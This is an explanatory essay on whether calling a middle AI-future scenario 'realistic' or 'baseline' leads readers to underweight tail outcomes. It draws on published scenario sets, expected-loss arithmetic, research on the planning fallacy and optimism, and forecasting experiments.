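# Does calling the middle scenario "realistic" distort how readers weigh AI futures?

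## Scenario sets, their labels, and what counts as distortion

A scenario is a description of one way the future might go, which people use to plan what they would do if it happened. Governments, central banks, companies and research institutes use scenarios when they do not trust a single forecast, and they have often done so for artificial intelligence (AI). They usually publish a scenario set, which is two or more different scenarios presented together for comparison. A common set has three: a slow or disappointing future, a fast or frightening one, and a middle scenario between them.

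Readers can easily mistake the middle scenario for the forecast, especially if it is labelled "baseline" or "realistic". They may then give too little weight to tail outcomes, which lie at the far end of the range and are usually improbable but often highly consequential. This is an old worry in futures studies, and some practitioners advise against sets of three altogether. Nobody seems to have tested it directly for AI by showing randomly assigned groups of readers the same scenario set, with the middle scenario labelled "realistic" for only one group. The evidence is therefore mostly indirect, and some of it counts against the worry.

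### How a scenario differs from a forecast

OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a section of an online textbook, contrasts scenarios with other methods of forecasting by judgment, which aim at a likely outcome. Each scenario "may have a low probability of occurrence". The section describes "best", "middle" and "worst" cases as the usual presentation. It places the benefit in the contrast between the extremes, which can lead to early contingency planning, and this suggests that the middle case is not the main purpose of the exercise.

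Publishers of AI scenarios mostly treat them as aids to planning and discussion rather than as predictions. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, gives policymakers five futures, presented as ways to test their plans rather than as predictions. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, built a July 2026 workshop around one slow and one fast scenario because it thought participants would do better with a concrete future than with "an abstract debate about probabilities".

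Leaving scenarios unweighted is a sensible way to run a workshop, but a reader who has a budget to divide needs to know how much weight to give each one. If the authors don't say, the reader will make up weights from whatever is available, including the scenarios' order and names.

### A chart and its readers

In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (June 2025), Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, a regional arm of the US central bank, take a chart of US output per person since 1870 and extend it to 2050 along four lines. One line continues the historical growth rate of about 1.9 percent a year. Another rises steeply, for a benign "singularity" in which machines surpass human intelligence and end scarcity. A third collapses, for a scenario in which machines turn malevolent and humanity goes extinct. Wynne and Derr see little empirical evidence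 for putting much weight on either extreme. "A more reasonable scenario", they suggest, might be one in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which comes to a few thousand dollars per person by 2050.

The chart spread widely, and in May 2026 the personal-finance site Moneywise explained it to savers in *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*. Moneywise first calls the line for the 0.3-point gain "the realistic middle path", then "the most likely one", and by the end the most plausible AI future "according to Fed economists".

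Wynne and Derr did not go that far. They gave a reason for doubting the two extremes, but many outcomes lie between them. The 0.3 figure is the bottom of Goldman Sachs's range, which runs up to 3.0 with a median of 1.5, and they offer no argument that 0.3 is more probable than 1.5. Moneywise points out that the middle of the Goldman range would mean a gain five times larger, but still tells savers to plan on the small one.

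Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, focuses on the outer lines, quoting their captions, "Singularity: Benign" and "Singularity: Extinction", and dismissing the first as a fantasy. The captions may not explain this reaction, and the word "reasonable" may not explain what Moneywise wrote, because both had other grounds. Richey objects that neither curve is based on a model. Moneywise cites a later Goldman analysis that found no meaningful link between AI adoption and productivity across the whole economy, which is a fair reason to expect little. The wording did shift from "reasonable" to "most likely", but the cause is unclear.

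Moneywise itself chose the word "realistic". Institutions that publish AI scenarios tend to call the middle one "baseline" or "central", and it is hard to find a clear case of an institution using "realistic".

### Position, likelihood and valence

A likelihood label, such as "realistic", "baseline" or "most likely", suggests how probable a scenario is. A valence label, such as "optimistic" or "worst case", marks a scenario as good or bad. In many scenario sets, the middle scenario has a likelihood label and its neighbours have valence labels, so readers see all these cues at once.

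*Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024), from the British think tank IPPR, presents three scenarios. The worst case has 7.9 million jobs lost and no gain in GDP, and the best case has no jobs lost. The "central scenario" has 4.4 million jobs lost and a gain of 6.3 percent of GDP. IPPR calls all three illustrative and says that the outcome depends on policy, so "central" may mean only that 4.4 million is roughly halfway between zero and 7.9 million. A reader could still take it for a forecast. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* similarly presents a "central case" alongside scenarios called "Breakthrough" and "Disappointment".

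Other publishers have separated these features, usually unintentionally. In 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported on a workshop where about 50 participants worked through two scenarios. The report states that there is no single "baseline" AI future that policymakers can assume with confidence, yet it calls the slower scenario "baseline diffusion" and the other "runaway diffusion". With only two scenarios, the set has a likelihood label but no middle position. "Baseline" may well have the meaning economic modellers often give it, the reference case against which they measure other scenarios. But both scenarios assume AI that can do a wide range of cognitive and manual work by the early 2030s, and a reader who takes "baseline" to mean "what we expect" will think that this is expected too.

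The reverse case, a middle position with no likelihood label, comes from Germany. appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* gives three projections for the next 36 months that differ only in how fast AI improves: Plateau, Continued Pace and Accelerated Pace. The names describe speed and nothing else. For likelihood the institute prints numbers, which in August 2026 stood at 5, 50 and 45 percent. (Strictly, appliedAI Institute says that these are projections of technical capability rather than full scenarios, since they leave out how societies respond. For the present purpose they work the same way.)

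A scenario's middle position may also mislead readers, because authors create it by choosing the scenarios on either side. In December 2023 the economist Anton Korinek set out three scenarios in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development*: "business as usual", artificial general intelligence (AI that can perform every human work task) in 20 years, and artificial general intelligence in five years. He called the 20-year scenario the "baseline". On the Dallas chart, which runs to 2050, a future of that kind would lie much nearer to the singularity than to the "more reasonable" line. The middle scenarios in both sets look moderate, but they describe very different worlds. Psychologists have also found that people favour middle options (the compromise effect) and that a figure seen early pulls later estimates towards it (anchoring), so position might matter even without a label.

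### What "realistic" can mean

People use the word in at least three senses, and the trouble begins when a writer has one in mind and the reader another.

In its strongest sense, "realistic" means most probable, and Moneywise ends up using it this way. In a weaker sense, it means feasible. A Freie Universität Berlin library page uses the weaker sense when it calls *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI far surpasses human abilities within this decade, "ein realistisches Szenario" ("a realistic scenario") for a possible development. The library probably doesn't mean that this future is the most likely one, and *AI 2027* is not a middle scenario. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) also judges feasibility, but avoids the riskier word "realistic". It finds it plausible that progress will stall, slow, continue or accelerate, and applies "plausible" to all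 four.

"Realistic" can also praise a temperament as sober and level-headed. The economics blog Money and Banking describes a panel of experts who most often put AI in a class with electricity and the car. It calls their claims large but "sober", and far from a catastrophic singularity. The same experts gave about a one-in-three chance that AI would reach the higher class of the printing press, so a sober view can leave a lot of probability outside its central guess.

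When an author calls only the middle of three scenarios "realistic", readers are likely to infer that the other two are not. The word can mean feasible, which several scenarios can be at once, but it seldom keeps that meaning when it is attached to just one. Readers assume that a writer who singles something out has a reason, just as most diners would wonder about the other dishes if a menu marked only one as fresh. "Realistic" can also mean sober, so a reader who worries about the severe scenario may feel a little foolish. "Baseline" has less of this effect, because being off the baseline doesn't sound like an insult.

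### Two tests of distortion

A label can change what readers think without misleading them. If authors have good grounds for believing that the middle scenario is the most probable, and say so, readers who give it more weight have learned something. Barr (2026) does this well in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, describes scenarios of gradual AI adoption, rapid growth with mass unemployment, and a stall. He says that research so far fits the gradual scenario better, reviews the evidence on productivity and jobs, and adds that this does not necessarily rule out the more extreme scenarios. This gives listeners a ranking, the grounds for it and its limits, whereas a label alone gives them at most the ranking.

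A presentation distorts how readers weigh the scenarios when it shifts their weights in a way that the information in it does not justify. How to detect this depends on whether the scenarios come with stated probabilities.

If the authors have given probabilities, one can compare readers' weights with theirs. Suppose readers of the German projections come away putting Continued Pace at 75 percent and Accelerated Pace at 20. They then give the fast projection 25 points less than the 45 percent appliedAI Institute gives it. This has practical consequences, because the institute ties some of its recommendations to that projection alone, including contingency plans for rapid job losses and emergency tax measures. Readers may disagree with the institute, and are entitled to, so it helps to ask them separately what they think the authors believe. A reader who gets that wrong has misread, whatever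 the reader's own opinion. Readers can also lower their estimate of the fast projection because they understood the authors correctly, as someone would who put acceleration at 80 percent before reading and 45 percent afterward.

When a scenario set is published without probabilities, readers' weightings can only be compared with one another. Researchers could randomly assign readers to see either the IPPR set as published or the same three descriptions named A, B and C. If the two groups weight the scenarios differently, the names caused the difference. Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in judgment caused by how the same facts are presented. The comparison cannot show which group is nearer the truth.

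A test for distortion must also keep the facts the same, which is difficult when the label expresses likelihood. If the authors use "central" to mean "we think this one most probable", removing the label also removes that information, and readers who saw it should answer differently from those who didn't. A fair test tells both groups in identical words what the authors believe about likelihood, or that they take no view, and varies only the scenario's name.

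### What ten points can do

How much this matters depends on the losses each scenario would bring. Suppose, with invented figures, that a set has a mild, a middle and a severe scenario, with probabilities of 25, 60 and 15 percent and losses of $0, $10 billion and $200 billion. The expected loss is the sum of each loss times its probability, which in billions is 0 + 6 + 30 = 36. The severe scenario accounts for $30 billion of the $36 billion, although it is the least probable.

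Now let a reader move ten points of probability into the middle. The result depends almost entirely on where the points come from.

| Weights on mild, middle and severe (percent) | Expected loss | Part due to the severe scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 60, 15 (as stated) | 36 | 30 |
| 25, 70, 5 (ten points from severe to middle) | 17 | 10 |
| 15, 70, 15 (ten points from mild to middle) | 37 | 30 |

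Moving ten percentage points of probability from the mild scenario to the middle one raises the expected loss by 1. Moving ten points from the severe scenario to the middle one lowers it by 19, because those two losses differ by 190. A pull towards the middle that takes equal probability from both sides therefore lowers the expected loss overall.

Words like "central" can refer to any of three averages. The mode is the most likely value, in this case 10. The median is the value with half the probability on each side, which is also 10, because the first 25 percent of the probability is at 0 and the next 60 percent is at 10. The mean is the probability-weighted average, which is 36, a loss that none of the three scenarios describes. The three averages are equal in a symmetrical distribution with a single peak. A long tail on one side pulls the mean towards it but leaves the mode, and often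 the median, about where they were.

After the reader has moved ten points out of the severe scenario, the mode and the median are still 10, but the mean has fallen by more than half. The reader still gives the same correct answer when asked what will most probably happen, so a survey with only that question would find no distortion.

A label also doesn't show which average it refers to, if any. Oxford Economics expects generative AI to make the US economy about 3.5 percent more productive over a decade and 4.5 percent more productive in the long run. It calls this its "measured baseline view" and says it lies towards the cautious end of published estimates, which for the long run range from around 1 percent to more than 12. A reader who took "baseline" to mean the midpoint of the evidence would therefore be wrong. In the German projections, Continued Pace is both the most probable scenario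 and the one that contains the median. But Plateau and Continued Pace have a combined probability of only 55 percent, so the median would move to acceleration if that scenario gained a few more points.

The effect is small when the worst scenario is mild. If the severe loss is 20 instead of 200, moving the ten points lowers the expected loss only from 9 to 8. The effect grows with the distance between the middle scenario and the worst one, and the worst one on the Dallas chart is extinction.

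## What people mean by a realistic prediction

Scenario writers decide which future to call realistic before readers see the set. Psychologists have tested how people make such judgments by asking them for best-case, worst-case and realistic predictions about their own lives. The realistic prediction is usually close to the best case rather than midway between the best and worst cases.

### The best-case heuristic

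*The Best-Case Heuristic* (Sjåstad and Van Bavel, 2023) reports four experiments with 2,900 Americans. Participants made predictions about the COVID-19 pandemic, romantic relationships and a future presidential election, giving what they considered the most realistic scenario, the best case or the worst case. On all three subjects, the realistic predictions were much closer to the best case than to the worst, and this held for people on both the political left and right.

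Hal Hershfield describes the fourth experiment in Avantis Investors' *Why Do We Mispredict the Future?* (2023). People estimated how likely they were to be in a happy relationship in five years, and how likely their own party was to win the next presidential election. One group gave best-case estimates, another worst-case estimates and a third realistic ones. Someone who has to give all three may feel obliged to make them differ, and using separate groups removed that pressure. The realistic and best-case answers were practically identical, and people gave both faster than the worst-case answers.

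Hershfield contrasts this with averaging the best and worst cases, which he thinks might give more accurate predictions. But a realistic prediction need not be the midpoint. Someone in a good marriage may be right to think it will probably stay good, however bad the worst case is. Finding out whether people are too hopeful requires comparing their predictions with what later happens.

### A thesis and its worst case

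Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 students who were finishing an honours thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They asked each student for three submission dates: a best estimate, the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and the date if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. They then waited to see when the students submitted.

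The best estimate averaged 33.9 days from the call, closer to the best case (27.4 days) than to the worst (48.6 days). The theses took 55.5 days on average, not counting four students who still hadn't submitted when the researchers stopped keeping records. About 30 percent of the students finished by their best-estimate date, and fewer than half finished even by their worst-case date.

Averaging the extremes would not have given the students an accurate prediction. The midpoint of 27.4 and 48.6 days is 38 days, more than two weeks too short, because on average the students had set both extremes too early.

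The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this pattern the planning fallacy. It means being confident that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. The students' estimates were still informative, since those who predicted later dates tended to finish later.

### Five attempts to make people gloomier

People may lean towards the best case only because they don't consider anything worse. If so, having them write out a pessimistic scenario should help. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tried this with students who had real deadlines in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*.

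In their first experiment, 78 students each wrote one scenario about an assignment due within three weeks: a best case, a worst case or a realistic one. Independent raters scored the scenarios for optimism on a ten-point scale, and the best cases averaged 8.5, the realistic ones 7.4 and the worst cases 2.7. The worst cases contained nearly six problems each, while the realistic ones contained about one for every two scenarios. The instructions quoted for the realistic group asked for "a future scenario of how the assignment will be completed". These scenarios therefore show what students describe when asked how the work will go, and may not show how they understand the word "realistic".

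The students then predicted when they would actually finish. Those who had written a worst case predicted 1.4 days before the deadline, about the same as the best-case group (1.5 days) and the realistic group (1.1 days). On average they finished almost exactly at the deadline, and a fifth missed it, although none had expected to. Still, the students had some justification for setting the worst cases aside, because the dates in those scenarios were too late by about as much as the predictions were too early.

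The second experiment let students write less pessimistic scenarios. Each of 107 students wrote a scenario, then twice imagined that what they had written had not come true and wrote another. In the three scenarios, they finished 1.9, 1.7 and 0.9 days before the deadline. Their final predictions averaged 1.7 days before it. When Newby-Clark and colleagues analyzed the three scenario dates together, only the first helped explain the final predictions. The students the researchers could reach afterwards had finished about one day early, very near the date in the third scenario, which the students had rated the least plausible.

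Because the best case had always come first, the third experiment varied the order. Some students wrote a best case and then a worst case, others did the reverse, and a control group wrote no scenarios. Final predictions averaged 2.0 days before the deadline in the best-case-first and control groups and 1.2 days in the worst-case-first group, differences small enough to be due to chance. In both orders, the final prediction was correlated with the best-case date but not reliably with the worst-case date. With only about 33 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and the students who began with the worst case did predict somewhat later dates. Newby-Clark and colleagues reply that samples of similar size were enough to reveal effects in their last two experiments.

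Those two experiments concerned income tax returns, due in Canada on April 30. In the fourth experiment, 98 students wrote a scenario in which they mailed their return on either April 2 (optimistic) or April 30 (pessimistic). The researchers told them to make the events either highly likely or highly unlikely. The students then predicted when they would actually finish. In the fifth, 98 other students each read one of these scenarios, along with the instructions its writer had received, and predicted when the writer had finished.

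| Scenario | Writers' predictions for themselves (days before deadline) | Observers' predictions for the writers (days before deadline) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, plausible | 19.5 | 24.3 |
| Optimistic, implausible | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| Pessimistic, plausible | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Pessimistic, implausible | 15.8 | 9.3 |

The writers named earlier dates after a plausible optimistic scenario than after an implausible one, but after a pessimistic scenario, plausibility made no reliable difference. By contrast, observers who read an optimistic scenario predicted a finish 21.6 days before the deadline on average, and those who read a pessimistic one predicted 6.4 days, although they all knew that the researchers had dictated the tone. Where the true dates were known, observers who read a pessimistic scenario were too pessimistic. They predicted a finish 6.1 days before the deadline for people who had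 finished 13.4 days before it.

Buehler and colleagues had found a similar reversal with a computer assignment. The students doing it expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8, while observers predicted 8.5. So people can take bad scenarios seriously, but they seem to find it hard when the plan is their own.

### Plans, plausibility and wishes

One explanation is that people predict by planning, and a plan describes things going right. Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71 percent of each student's thoughts were about plans, 7 percent were about past experience, good or bad, and 3 percent were about problems that might come up.

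In another of their studies, recalling past assignments did little to correct students' optimism. On average, the optimism disappeared only when students also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible scenario in which that happened. This group predicted an average of 7.0 days and took 7.0. Individual predictions were still wrong by about two days because some students were now too pessimistic. The exercise may have worked where those of Newby-Clark and colleagues failed because students based the unwelcome scenario on their own records, but the researchers could not separate the effect of the record from that of the scenario.

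A second explanation is that pessimistic scenarios are hard to believe. A story in which six things go wrong before one deadline sounds like a run of bad luck, and both the writers and the outside raters in the first experiment found the worst cases less plausible than the others. This probably explains some of the neglect, but it can't easily explain all of it, because even the plausible pessimistic tax scenarios didn't change their writers' predictions. The statistical support for that contrast was borderline, however.

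Newby-Clark and colleagues prefer a third explanation, wishful thinking, in which people want to finish early and so dismiss any evidence that they won't. Sjåstad and Van Bavel offer a related account, in which the best case comes to mind first and people unknowingly report what they want to happen. In *Fast optimism, slow realism?*, Sjåstad and Baumeister (2020) found in four experiments that people made more optimistic predictions when they answered quickly than when they answered slowly. This gives the account some support, but the quick, hopeful answers may come from people's plans as easily as from their wishes.

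To show that wanting an outcome makes people expect it more, an effect called the desirability bias, researchers have to change how much people want the outcome and keep everything else the same. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviews the experiments that did this.

Many of the experiments used a pack of cards with a known share of marked ones. Participants learned that drawing a marked card would win or lose them something, then predicted whether they would draw one. Across the games of chance, the odds of predicting an outcome were about 2.3 times as high when people wanted it as when they did not. When people judged how likely the outcome was, wanting it made practically no difference (0.01 of a standard deviation). In more lifelike settings, such as a darts match between two teams, wanting an outcome raised its judged probability slightly,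 by 0.2 of a standard deviation, but results varied between studies.

Wanting an outcome seems to affect whether people predict it more than how probable they say it is. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that the wish may act as a tie-breaker, and the effect did tend to be largest when the chances were even. Having to pick one future as the realistic one is more like naming a card than stating a probability, which may be a reason to ask authors for percentages as well.

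Krizan and Windschitl's review does not settle what happened with the theses and tax returns, because it left out outcomes that people can control. They excluded these because someone who wants to finish early can work harder, and is then right to expect an earlier finish. Desires also don't always make people optimistic. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017), which reports an unsuccessful search for a bias of this kind, describes an earlier experiment in which people estimated how likely a farmer's daughter was to pick a bad apple at random. They gave higher estimates when the bad apples were fatally poisonous than when they were merely sour.

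Planning is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Students' reported thoughts were mostly plans, and observers, who had no plan to carry out, were not generally too optimistic. Wishful thinking may well contribute, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests.

### From students to scenario authors

In these experiments, people make their own predictions, often about themselves. Readers of a report on AI are given scenarios that someone else has written and labelled, so they are in some ways more like the observers in the tax return study. Those observers took pessimistic scenarios seriously, even too seriously, so this research is not evidence that readers ignore frightening AI scenarios. But each observer saw only one scenario and had nothing at stake, whereas readers of a scenario set see several and may have a good deal at stake. Experiments that give people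 a set of finished scenarios are closer to what these readers face.

People can also be optimistic about their own lives without being optimistic about society. *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright* (2026) cites research in the United States, Canada, France, Britain and Turkey in which people expected more bad events than good ones in their country's future, although its title reports a different result for China. *Public perceptions of health and economic impacts during COVID-19* (2025) describes a survey in the United States, Britain and Germany in which 66 percent of people thought the pandemic had hurt them less economically than it had hurt their country. Only 16 percent thought their country had suffered less than the world economy. But Oner, Szpunar and colleagues (2025) found that people in 15 countries expected the pandemic to end sooner at home than elsewhere.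 A reader might therefore be hopeful about AI's effect on their own job and gloomy about its effect on jobs nationally.

The findings apply more directly to authors, especially those forecasting their own work. An AI company predicting its own progress is in much the same position as a student estimating when a thesis will be finished. If it treats its plan as the realistic scenario, it may expect new capabilities too soon. It may also wrongly expect its safety measures to be ready on time, which would make the scenario look safer than it should. An economist who studies the effects of other people's AI has less of a plan to defend and may err in either direction. This is an extrapolation from student assignments, and teams with formal forecasting methods may do better.

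Experts tend to rate the futures they consider desirable as more probable. *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?* (2022) reports a Delphi study, a structured survey of experts, in which participants rated scenarios for desirability and probability. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.43 for the future, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The experts may have expected changes because they hoped for them, but they may also have had good reason to expect desirable changes, or have come to like the changes they expected.

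A reader who finds a "realistic" scenario between a best case and a worst case may assume that its author weighed both fairly. The thesis students' best estimates also fell between their own best and worst cases, but about 70 percent of the students missed theirs.

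## What happens when forecasters are given several scenarios

Scenario planners have long warned, based on consulting experience, that people given three scenarios will take the middle one as their forecast and forget the other two. Researchers have tested parts of this warning by giving people finished scenarios and asking them for predictions or decisions. Participants did seem to neglect some of what they read, but the scenario they neglected was not always the extreme one. In one experiment, scenarios made people pay more attention to the worst futures.

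### Two, three or four scenarios

*Scenario success criteria* (Bradfield, 2012) collects several decades of planners' advice on how many scenarios to write. Three of the planners it cites, Mandel, Calvin and Schwartz, noticed that managers in companies that had traditionally used three scenarios concentrated on the middle one, which they usually took to be the most likely, and disregarded the others. Schwartz still favoured two or three scenarios, with at least one that would frighten managers into thinking again without convincing them that they had no options.

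These managers may have been reacting to the middle scenario's name as well as its position. Linneman and Klein surveyed companies and found that scenario users wrote three on average and distinguished them as optimistic, most likely and pessimistic. Calling one scenario "most likely" gave managers a reason to plan for it. Linneman and Klein also observed that once people have identified one scenario as the most probable, it is hard to keep them interested in the others.

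McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios*, by a consultant with 25 years' experience building them, warns that if you "show three," then "people always pick the middle one." It recommends showing at least four, so that people have to discover which way they lean.

Adding a fourth scenario may not stop people from favouring the middle, judging by the same article's description of managers. They tend to choose the one or two scenarios closest to present conditions and dismiss the extremes, either because they "won't happen" or because normal expectations would no longer apply if they did. Given four scenarios ranging from terrible to excellent, they can still focus only on the inner two. The article also advises against arranging scenarios along a single scale, since without a scale there is no middle. But it recommends that planners identify the most probable scenario and make it the base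 case, because decision-makers "expect and deserve" a specific view. These recommendations are consistent if the aim is for people to favour a scenario because of its probability rather than its position.

Other planners prefer two scenarios. Schnaars recommended two based on his own experience, and Beck, drawing on work at Shell, found that two were often "perfectly viable". Several writers worried that more scenarios would overwhelm readers and blur together. But Wilson pointed out that people turn a pair into "good" and "bad", much as they turn three into "low", "medium" and "high". Durance and Godet think even four is too restrictive and prefer five or six. Bradfield found no empirical evidence showing which number is right.

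The range of scenarios may matter more than the number. In the Long Now Foundation's *scenario planning for the long term*, a speaker from the Global Business Network, a scenario consultancy, recalls a meeting about Mexico at which the firm offered three scenarios: good, better and best. Two weeks later the peso collapsed. The speaker blames the failure on a lack of diversity among the people in the room. Without the middle scenario, the clients would still have had only "good" and "best" to consider.

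Wilson, and also Amara and Lipinski, proposed another remedy: give each scenario a distinctive theme and present them all as equally likely. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) reports that practitioners at Shell, GBN and the research institute SRI International also treated scenarios as equally likely, because they wanted companies to plan for every one. This may stop readers from favouring the middle scenario, but it can also mislead them. If forecasters privately give the severe scenario a 5 percent chance, readers who treat all three as equally likely will give it 33 percent.

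One problem with naming a most likely scenario is that a detailed scenario can be more probable than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Linstone illustrates this with a scenario containing 20 events, each with a 90 percent chance of happening. If the events are independent, the chance that all of them happen is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent.

### Why Shell kept the familiar future

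The best-known advocate of three scenarios was Pierre Wack, who directed the Shell planning division that developed the company's scenarios in the 1970s. He wanted one "surprise-free" scenario, which continues current trends and expectations, and two others that each portray a very different world. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, admits that the surprise-free future rarely happens but calls it "essential in the package" because managers recognize their own outlook in it. He thought that if managers saw only futures that seemed alien to them, they would probably feel threatened and reject the whole exercise.

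A surprise-free scenario need not be a middle scenario. The four scenarios in Shell's first exploratory set under the new method differed in kind, so none lay between the others. In the surprise-free one, existing expectations held. In the second, oil-producing governments tripled their tax take. In the third, the economy grew at half the expected rate, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power took demand away from oil.

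Wack also challenged the familiar future. In September 1972 his team presented top management with six scenarios in two families. The first family, which the planners considered most likely, led to a disruption of the oil supply. The second assumed, as most Shell managers did, that there would somehow be enough oil, and the planners spelled out what that would take.

They called one of this second family the "three-miracles" scenario. The first miracle was that every oil province would have the necessary reserves. Shell's exploration staff gave each province about a 30 percent chance of this, but saw only a very small chance that all of them would. (With three independent provinces, for example, the chance would be under 3 percent.) The second was that the producing countries would pump as much as consumers wanted, even when they had no use for the money. The third was that there would be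 no war, accident or unusual peak in demand, since the industry would have no spare capacity to deal with one. Managers who had considered growth as usual a safe assumption could now see that it depended on all three.

Even so, Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had learned from the scenarios. The following year, before the oil shock that autumn, his team made the disruption the surprise-free scenario. Two "phantom" scenarios reflected the managers' optimism by having the disruption come five or 15 years late. The team used these to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

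Wack's account supports including a scenario that readers already believe, provided that the authors then examine it as critically as the others. But Wack ran the programme he describes, and Shell had no comparison group. He also came to think that six scenarios had been "far too many" and had lacked proper names. He begins a second article that year by recalling another futurist's set of six, which he found "impenetrable".

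### An experiment with a middle scenario

A 1987 experiment by Schnaars and Topol came close to testing the planners' warning. People made point forecasts, or single best estimates, using past data and optimistic, pessimistic and "middle ground" scenarios. The scenarios made them more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate, according to a brief description of the experiment in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand forecasts* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019).

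This result does not show that the forecasters relied on the middle scenario. Citing Schnaars and Topol, Goodwin and colleagues suggest that people may focus on one favoured scenario, such as the middle one, and discount the rest, but they do not report measuring this. The forecasters might have become more confident because they settled on the middle scenario, or simply because they had more to read. Goodwin and colleagues cite other research in which extra information raised people's confidence more than the information justified.

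### Sixty-eight students and two neutral titles

Goodwin and colleagues left the middle scenario out of their own experiment because they wanted to draw attention to extreme levels of demand. They recruited 68 business students completing a forecasting course at Bilkent University in Turkey. Each student saw graphs of weekly demand for six mobile phones and tablets over 20 weeks. For each product, the student forecast demand in week 21, stated the probability that actual demand would fall within 5 percent of that forecast, and decided how many units to produce. The factory could make 750 units in total.

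The researchers had generated artificial demand figures for each product by adding random variation to a constant average of 125 units. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of that variation, was 12.5 units for three of the products and 25 for the other three. The best forecast was therefore always 125, although the students did not know this.

Twenty-three students saw only the graphs. Another 23 also read a weakly optimistic and a weakly pessimistic scenario for each product, and the remaining 22 read strongly worded versions. The scenarios were titled only "Scenario A" and "Scenario B". For one phone, the weak Scenario A mentioned good reviews and possibly "slightly higher demand", while Scenario B described a supplier dispute that might lead to "somewhat lower demand". In the strong versions, the company strongly expected even higher demand in Scenario A and saw a very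 high possibility of significantly lower demand in Scenario B.

| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Implied standard deviation, steadier products (true value 12.5) | Implied standard deviation, more variable products (true value 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.88 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Weak scenarios | 24.27 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.37 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

The students who read scenarios made larger errors than those who saw only the graphs, and the difference was statistically significant. A commercial forecasting program using the same past data had an average error of 10.67.

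The last two columns show how much variation in demand the students' stated confidence implied. For a steadier product, someone who forecast 125 and understood the variation would have given about a 38 percent chance of being within 5 percent. A student who gave 79 percent was acting as if the standard deviation were 5. Of the 408 estimates, only six implied too much variation. Reading about both a good and a bad future did not reliably change the variation that students' estimates implied. The measure is indirect, however, because nobody asked the students about extreme levels of demand. A student might have taken a collapse in sales more seriously without much changing the stated chance of being within 5 percent.

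The scenarios also led to worse production decisions. If customers' orders had followed the true distribution, the students without scenarios would have sold an average of 665 units, compared with 628 for the weak-scenario group and 643 for the strong-scenario group. With the best possible plan, they would have sold 696. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with the program's and corrected the plans to use the full capacity, the groups no longer differed reliably. Since all three groups had left capacity unused at similar rates, Goodwin and colleagues attribute the worse decisions to the worse forecasts.

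### Why two opposite scenarios did not cancel out

A student who gave equal weight to a good scenario and an equally strong bad one should have made roughly the forecast that the graph alone suggested. To find out why this did not happen, the researchers looked at how the forecasts depended on demand in the final week. People who forecast from graphs tend to give too much weight to the latest figure, and these students did too. When final-week demand for a steadier product was 10 units above its average, forecasts were about 11 units higher among students without scenarios and about 15 units higher among those with them. For every product, demand had also just moved in the same direction, so the last figure looked like the start of a trend.

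Goodwin and colleagues conclude that the students paid attention to whichever scenario agreed with the latest figure and discounted the other, believing the good reviews after a good week and the supplier dispute after a bad one. This explanation fits the data, but the researchers did not observe the discounting itself. Reading stories about change might also make people more likely to mistake a random movement for a real one, whichever story they prefer. A group that read only one scenario, or some irrelevant text about the product, would have helped separate these explanations.

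The students who read scenarios were not generally more optimistic or pessimistic than those who did not. In Newby-Clark and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, students favoured the best case when predicting their own deadlines. The students here were forecasting a phone's sales rather than their own plans, and the recent data may have influenced their forecasts more than hope did.

The demand figures were artificial, so the scenarios contained no useful information, and any student who acted on either one was likely to move away from the right answer. In a real forecast, a supplier dispute would be worth knowing about, so the experiment is weak evidence that scenarios make forecasts worse in general. It is better evidence that presenting two opposed scenarios does not automatically produce a balanced judgment, even when neither has a flattering name and there is no middle one to choose.

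Readers of AI scenarios might do the same, favouring the fast scenario after several months of rapid progress and the slow one after a disappointing model release. This is an extrapolation from phone sales, but researchers could test it against the planners' warning. If the planners are right, readers should prefer the middle scenario whatever the latest news is.

The strength of the wording also made no significant difference to the students' errors. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the strong and weak versions may not have differed enough, or that people find it hard to turn the strength of a verbal argument into a number. If the second explanation is correct, writing a severe scenario more forcefully may do little to make readers take it more seriously.

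### Scenarios beside a model's forecast

Reports often put scenarios around a central projection from a statistical model. Önkal, Sayim and Gönül (2013) studied a similar setup in *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*. They gave participants past data and a model's forecast, along with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither. Participants made forecasts individually and then agreed on others as a group. Goodwin and colleagues report that the scenarios made people more confident when they expressed their forecasts as ranges, whereas one would hope that reading about an extreme future would make them less confident.

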